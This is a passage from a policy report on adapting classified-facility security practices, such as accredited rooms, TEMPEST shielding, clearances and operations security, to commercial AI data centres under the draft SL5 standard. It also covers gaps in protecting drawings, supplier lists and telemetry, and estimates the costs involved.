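In *Imperatives for Meeting Risk Management and Efficiencies Goals for Industry Classified Facilities*, two former officials, Mark Spangler and Rick Adler, argue that much of the money is wasted. ICD 705 and its specifications allow officials to adapt protection to the threats at each site, but Spangler and Adler say agencies tend to apply every requirement as a checklist. They think this can overprotect some sites and underprotect others. Industry representatives made a similar complaint about a draft TEMPEST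 assessment tool, which was tending to label every scenario "high risk". If every site gets the same rating, the tool cannot help an agency decide where to spend its money. Both criticisms come from people who work with or for contractors, but they are consistent with the specifications' emphasis on assessing each site.

Sharing a facility can reduce the cost. A new pilot programme lets small contractors and universities do secret work on a provider's approved systems instead of building their own. But a thief who got into those systems could reach several organisations' secrets, as with a shared cloud.

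Information about classified work can also leak from less protected places. The Department of Homeland Security feared that thieves had taken its floor plans from Johnson Controls, and Salt Typhoon took network diagrams from the Army National Guard. Neither case involved a known break-in at a SCIF, and thicker walls would not have prevented either. In Vietnam, the US military already had conventional security in place when its aircraft gave away its raids. It lost 228 fixed-wing aircraft on missions against North Vietnam between January and September 1966, according to a National Security Agency history quoted by Station HYPO, though nobody knows how many of those losses resulted from advance warning.

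## Which classified practices carry over to a commercial AI data centre, and at what cost?

An AI company can copy a classified facility's walls, alarms, escorts and document rules, but it lacks a government's power to search official records, prosecute people who leak, or refuse to let a building open. The SL5 Task Force's draft standard is the most detailed public attempt to adapt the classified rules. It mainly protects models and research, and covers drawings, supplier lists and telemetry only indirectly.

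### The SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of the draft in March 2026. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Contributors include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, who do not necessarily endorse the whole document. The draft is mainly for a company whose models are close to doing AI research on their own, because a hostile state would then have strong reasons to steal the models or stop the company from using them.

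The draft divides a site into Red Zones and Black Zones. Any system with a network path to protected information must be in a Red Zone, an enclosed space built to meet part of ICD 705, the directive on intelligence facilities. Areas without such a path are Black Zones and can be in the same building. The Red Zone network has no outside connection, and the weights are in isolated sections of it called Weight Enclaves. People enter a Red Zone through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors, and may not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones.

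Shielding keeps radio signals inside the Red Zone, and separate power equipment is meant to keep the power lines from revealing information about the computing. Racks that process the most sensitive models get their own 100-decibel shielding, which lets through a ten-billionth of a signal's power. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether the racks need that much.

Every job has one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office access to custody of the weights. At the third level, employees report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At the fourth, they also give notice of travel, and at the fifth, they accept restrictions that continue after they leave the job. Only people at the fifth level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be there at all times.

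The company keeps an inventory of its suppliers, assesses each one continuously and passes its security requirements down to subcontractors. It inspects critical hardware, for example with X-rays, and tests a sample of AI chips before accepting them. It also has to approach chip makers years in advance, because they must build some security features into the chip design.

### What the draft leaves out

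Thiergart and colleagues list four kinds of critical asset: the most capable models, AI research and software, the inputs to models, and their outputs. A log of customers' prompts and replies would probably count as inputs and outputs. Facility drawings, supplier lists and power readings are not on the list. Elsewhere the draft defines protected information as "covered models and secrets" but does not define "secrets", so one company could include its power diagrams while another includes only research and passwords.

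The draft adds guidance to 43 controls, all but one of them from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. It does not include SC-38, the catalogue's general control for operations security, or SR-7, which applies operations security to suppliers. The task force has not necessarily rejected these controls, because version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, and the complete standard is to build on Impact Level 6, an existing US military baseline.

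Some of the 43 controls could still help. Under SA-4, purchase contracts should include requirements for protecting security documents, and a company could apply this to the drawings it sends to an engineering firm. But the task force's guidance on SA-4 is about chips and shielded racks, and SR-13 requires the supplier inventory without explaining how to protect it from theft.

The most important gap is in the rules for construction. A government project needs an approved construction security plan before anyone awards the building contract. Thiergart and colleagues cite the specifications that contain this rule, but their summary of the facility requirements does not mention the plan or the handling of drawings. They also let the company choose which parts of ICD 705 apply, depending on whether it worries only about theft of weights and encryption keys or also about sabotage and theft of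 research. A company worried only about weights and keys could reasonably decide that its wiring diagrams do not matter.

By the task force's own test, control of drawings belongs in the first version. A company cannot recall drawings that thousands of builders have already seen, although it can still install new locks or move its weights when it decides to adopt SL5. If it is designing a site that it expects will need SL5 in 2029, it already has to limit who receives the drawings.

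The isolated network would protect some telemetry as a side effect. A chip maker's support staff could no longer read the cluster's sensors remotely, so a thief could not steal those readings from the chip maker, but repairs might take longer. The cooling plant may be outside the Red Zone, however, and the draft leaves open how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression that several Red Zones share.

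### NIST, RAND and AI705

Guo and Tomlinson, in their draft for NIST, concentrate on the machines and networks that run AI work. They name the theft of models and data as a major threat, but do not discuss drawings or supplier lists as secrets. They come closest to discussing telemetry when they warn about baseboard management controllers, small processors that let administrators control a server remotely. These controllers record temperature, power draw and fan speed, and researchers have found flaws that could let an attacker take full control of one. Guo and Tomlinson treat these flaws mainly as a way to take over the server, not to learn what the cluster is doing.

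They also recommend much more logging. To detect attacks and pass audits, an operator would record customers' requests, the models' replies, and who used which data. These logs would also create a larger archive to steal, so the operator would need a rule for how long to keep each log and who may read it.

NIST accepted comments on the draft until 25 September 2026. The separate initiative on buildings, power and cooling controls, suppliers and staff will be more relevant to operational secrets.

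Two other standards could fill part of the gap. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop (NIST, 2026) lists a talk by Jair Aguirre on a RAND standard for SL3, the level meant to stop criminal groups and disgruntled employees. It also lists a talk by Luis Cosio of the SL5 Task Force on AI705, an adaptation of ICD 705 for AI data centres. According to its title, AI705 covers secure work areas and protection against interception of signals that equipment gives off. The agenda does not show whether either standard protects drawings, supplier lists or telemetry.

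RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, has a similar focus to the SL5 draft. It describes buildings that would run only finished models, with one-way data links between their parts. The design aims to protect weights, algorithms and inference data, meaning the information that passes through a model in use. Inference data overlaps with usage logs, but none of the three categories clearly includes the building's own plans.

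### What transfers

The table compares classified practices with their nearest equivalents for an AI company. The last two columns rest partly on judgement, because no company has publicly reported applying the whole set.

| Classified practice | AI equivalent | What transfers | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accredited rooms | Red Zones | Walls, alarms, mantraps | An accreditor from outside the company |
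| Construction security plans and rules for unclassified drawings | None spelled out in the SL5 draft; contract clauses | Secure file servers, checks on builders, approval before bidding | Penalties for strangers who obtain a copy |
| Security clearances | Five sensitivity levels | Disclosure forms, interviews, monitoring | Government records and legal powers |
| Facility clearances and checks on foreign ownership | Supplier assessments and lists of approved bidders | Questions about owners, duties for subcontractors | An official finding that several customers can rely on |
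| Operations security | None in the SL5 draft | The whole five-step method | Secret intelligence about who is watching |
| TEMPEST | Shielded rooms and racks | Metal, filters, distance | A way to hide the site's total power use |
| Compartments | Weight Enclaves and limits on who sees each insight | Separate systems, need-to-know access | Criminal penalties for passing information on |
| Classifying a combination of facts | A company list of sensitive combinations | Written guides and labels | Legal force outside the company's contracts |

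Operations security transfers most completely because it needs no special building or legal power. Clearances lose the most in the transfer.

### Vetting people without a government's help

The task force's replacement for a clearance begins with a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the US government's. The company checks the answers against sources private employers may lawfully use. At the two highest levels, it also interviews the applicant and people who know them. It cannot ask an intelligence agency whether an applicant's former colleague works for a foreign service. Lying on the government's form can be a crime, but a company can usually only reject or dismiss someone who lies on its form.

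The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Linwei Ding copied Google's files for about 11 months, so someone at the highest level could do the same between two screenings. Continuous monitoring is supposed to catch this, but Thiergart and colleagues are unsure how much of it California and Illinois privacy laws allow. They also have not decided how to screen staff who are not US citizens or who work in foreign offices.

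Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough for SL5. To get government vetting, a company may need a classified contract, an arrangement to receive government information, or a new law. Any of these would give the government a larger role in the company's hiring.

The sensitivity levels also suit employees better than the outsiders who hold most drawings. The draft assigns levels to outside developers of hardware and critical components, but does not clearly cover architects, electrical engineers or printers of building plans. A company could extend the levels to them, but a small firm might refuse to have its staff interviewed for one client.

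### Who approves the building?

In the SL5 draft, the company's chief security officer or the site's security manager accredits the facility. The chief security officer reports to executives who want the building to open, and the site manager may have to approve their own work. Government rules partly avoid these conflicts of interest by having an agency official accredit the building and barring that official from also holding delegated power to grant exceptions. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether self-certification gives any meaningful assurance.

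A company could copy the division of powers by letting its security officer accredit the site but requiring a board committee to approve any exceptions. It could also hire outside inspectors for a second opinion. They would need the drawings, which would mean another copy that could be stolen, but the company could reduce that risk by having them study the plans on site.

Self-certification is popular because government accreditation can take more than a year, and a company that builds as fast as SpaceX is unlikely to wait that long.

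### Builders, landlords and shared suppliers

Classified construction projects usually have a fixed design and an end date. An AI site may keep adding halls and replacing chips while the older halls are running, so it may always have visiting crews. Under the SL5 draft, everyone below the fifth level needs a continuous escort in a Red Zone. Suppose 200 visiting technicians work each shift and one escort can watch five of them. The site then needs 40 escorts a shift, or 120 to cover three shifts a day, before allowing for holidays and illness. Each escort must have the same level as the people who look after the weights, and is another insider who could be bribed.

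The company could put pumps, chillers and switchgear outside the Red Zone, so that most contractors never enter it. It would then need far fewer escorts, but the equipment a saboteur most wants to reach would be in a less protected area. The escort rule also does little during the original construction, when the building contains no models but more outsiders learn its layout than at any other time.

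Companies that rent space have less control. Guo and Tomlinson describe a "trust dilemma" between customers who want to keep their data private, model owners who want to protect their models, and operators who need to protect the data centre from both. Confidential computing reduces the problem by keeping data encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, so the operator cannot read it. But the operator can still measure how much power the chips use and how much heat they give off. It also owns the drawings and may show the same floor plan to a competitor looking for space. A large AI developer can lease a whole building and negotiate the right to approve such disclosures, while a small one may have to accept the landlord's terms.

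Intrusive staff checks are also harder to require of suppliers with many customers. A defence contractor may accept them because it cannot get classified work otherwise, but a pump manufacturer that makes 1 percent of its sales to an AI company has little reason to vet its whole workforce. The AI company could ask the manufacturer for a small named team, which limits who sees its files but may delay repairs when the team is busy.

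Security advice conflicts on how many suppliers to use. In its principles for data centres, the Security Industry Association (SIA, 2026) recommends fewer systems and vendors, while Thiergart and colleagues recommend several sources for critical parts where possible. Both can be right for different items. A second manufacturer of replacement pumps needs only the pump's specifications, whereas a second firm of architects would need the drawings and add much less protection.

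To get a security feature into a future chip, the company has to describe its needs to the chip maker before the design is final. These early talks may reveal when it plans to build and how much it intends to buy. It can limit what it reveals by making the request through an industry group, possibly the task force.

### The costs in money, time and research

The extra walls may be a small part of a site's cost. The 100-megawatt site in the earlier example has about 1,000 racks. If each needs 50 square feet including the aisles, the computer halls cover 50,000 square feet. At the SCIF prices given earlier, $350 to $1,000 per square foot, they would cost $17.5 million to $50 million. That is about 1.5 to 4 percent of the $1.2 billion the site would cost at Epoch AI's $12 million per megawatt. The true figure would probably be higher, because SCIFs are mostly offices and a computer hall has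 far more pipes and cables passing through its walls, and shielded racks would add more.

Delay could easily cost more than construction. Suppose the site's 71,000 chips cost $30,000 each and stay useful for four years. They would lose about $44 million in value each month they sat idle. A two-month delay would cost nearly $90 million, unless the company knew about it early enough to postpone delivery of the chips.

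The burden on research is harder to measure. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find that their first two levels of protection for algorithmic insights impose little burden. The third adds formal data classification, programmes to detect disloyal insiders, divided networks and checks on suppliers. They think a company could still manage this within a recognisable corporate structure.

The fourth and fifth levels would probably change how the organisation works. Staff might need isolated, shielded facilities and government-standard vetting, and researchers might face limits on travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting insights to conflict more sharply with productivity than protecting weights, because an insight can be in any conversation or document. Some applicants would presumably choose a competitor with fewer restrictions, especially if the rules still applied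 after they left the job. Some of the measures may be impossible without government help.

If restrictions made research 20 percent slower, a rough calculation suggests that after one year the company would need about 25 percent more computing to match what it could have achieved without them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms have made a given amount of computing roughly three times as effective each year. With the slowdown, the gain after one year would be 3 to the power of 0.8, or about 2.4 times.

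The same slowdown delays the company's progress by 2.4 months a year. Suppose that a theft would give a competitor six months of progress, and that the company considers this as bad as losing six months itself. The restrictions are then worthwhile only if they reduce the yearly chance of a theft by more than 40 percentage points. A government might consider the theft much worse than the delay if the thief were a hostile state, so it could want the restrictions even when the company did not.

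Restricting access to information slows research mostly when the information is research insights. A researcher improving a training method seldom needs the building's wiring diagram, so the company can restrict the diagram without slowing the research. Cluster telemetry and the network layout are exceptions, because researchers use both to find out why a training run has slowed down or failed. The company could give each team access to the readings from its own run and remove that access when the run ends.

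### Legal and voluntary duties

American law gives AI companies little specific guidance on operational secrets. ARI, an advocacy group, reports in *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) that the AI sector is not formally designated as critical infrastructure. The sector therefore lacks the arrangements for sharing information, mapping assets and setting protection standards that this designation could bring.

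NIST's draft is voluntary, but the law firm Wiley expects that parts of the final version could enter government contracts, as earlier NIST publications have (*A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, 2026). An AI company that sells to the government might then have to follow those parts, and might require its suppliers to follow them too.

Companies' safety frameworks are also a weak basis for protecting drawings. In these documents, which may be voluntary or legally required, developers explain how they will prevent catastrophic harm from their models. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for such a document, based mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A wiring diagram is relevant to such a framework if it could help someone steal a dangerous model, but may not be if it would only help someone cut off the power.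 For example, an earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for an analysis of threats to sensitive assets, but its purpose was to protect model weights from theft.

Other proposals would require companies to reveal more. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes a US Senate bill, S.5054, that would cover data centres with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more. Operators would have to give federal agencies key operational information, including estimates of water use for new sites. These estimates would reveal little about a building's layout, but the agencies would need rules for handling any more detailed records they received.

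Trade-secret law gives companies a more immediate reason to act, because it requires owners to take reasonable steps to protect their secrets. A company that labels its drawings, records who received them and requires their return will find it easier to prove a theft in court, even if these controls failed to prevent it.

### How much should a company adopt?

One argument for adopting few classified practices is that there is no public case of stolen drawings helping someone sabotage an AI data centre, while criminals regularly get in through stolen passwords and unpatched software. A company that spends money on shielded rooms may have less for these ordinary problems. Private vetting and self-accreditation could also make a facility look more secure than it is. If competitors do not adopt the same restrictions, a company that does may fall behind without making the technology any safer.

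In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the first-named researcher on RAND's 2024 report, argues for moving quickly. He warns that AI systems already face sophisticated state hackers, and that AI models will make less well-funded attackers more capable. As models become more valuable, the ordinary crimes of the past become a poorer guide to what a state might attempt. Buildings, vetting programmes and secure chips take years to prepare, so a company that waits for a serious attack will start too late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* adds that increasingly autonomous systems must be kept from hostile control, which would matter even to a company that did not fear losing customers.

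These arguments conflict most over expensive measures for research staff. For drawings and supplier lists, the cheaper classified practices are worth adopting even if the estimated danger is fairly low. Suppose a site has a 10 percent chance of later needing SL5, and leaked drawings would then force the company to spend $50 million rearranging its equipment. If a leak were otherwise certain, controls that halved its likelihood would be worth up to $2.5 million. Secure file sharing and a few extra staff could plausibly cost less than that, but a fully shielded campus could not.

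A company can do much to limit who receives its designs before it chooses a builder. SIA recommends involving security staff before anyone buys land or signs a lease. They could decide then which drawings bidders need. If five bidders each share a complete set with ten subcontractors, 55 firms receive it. If the bidders price the work from a reduced set and only the winner and its ten subcontractors get the rest, 11 firms receive the complete set. The bids may be less accurate, so the company should expect to pay somewhat more to cover the uncertainty.

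An AI organisation could add SR-7 and SC-38 to its own rules without waiting for the next version of the SL5 standard. For example, the purchasing department could remove the site's name from orders for standard parts, and contractors who service the chillers could receive fault alarms instead of a complete record of the building's power use. If the contractors need a power record, one-minute averages would hide the rapid cycle that can reveal a training run.

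Staff would also need a short guide to the combinations that matter most, such as a floor plan with the names of the alarm firm's engineers. They could keep the plan and the names in separate folders and ask a manager before combining them. Busy staff would probably stop reading a guide that listed hundreds of combinations, even though it would be more complete.
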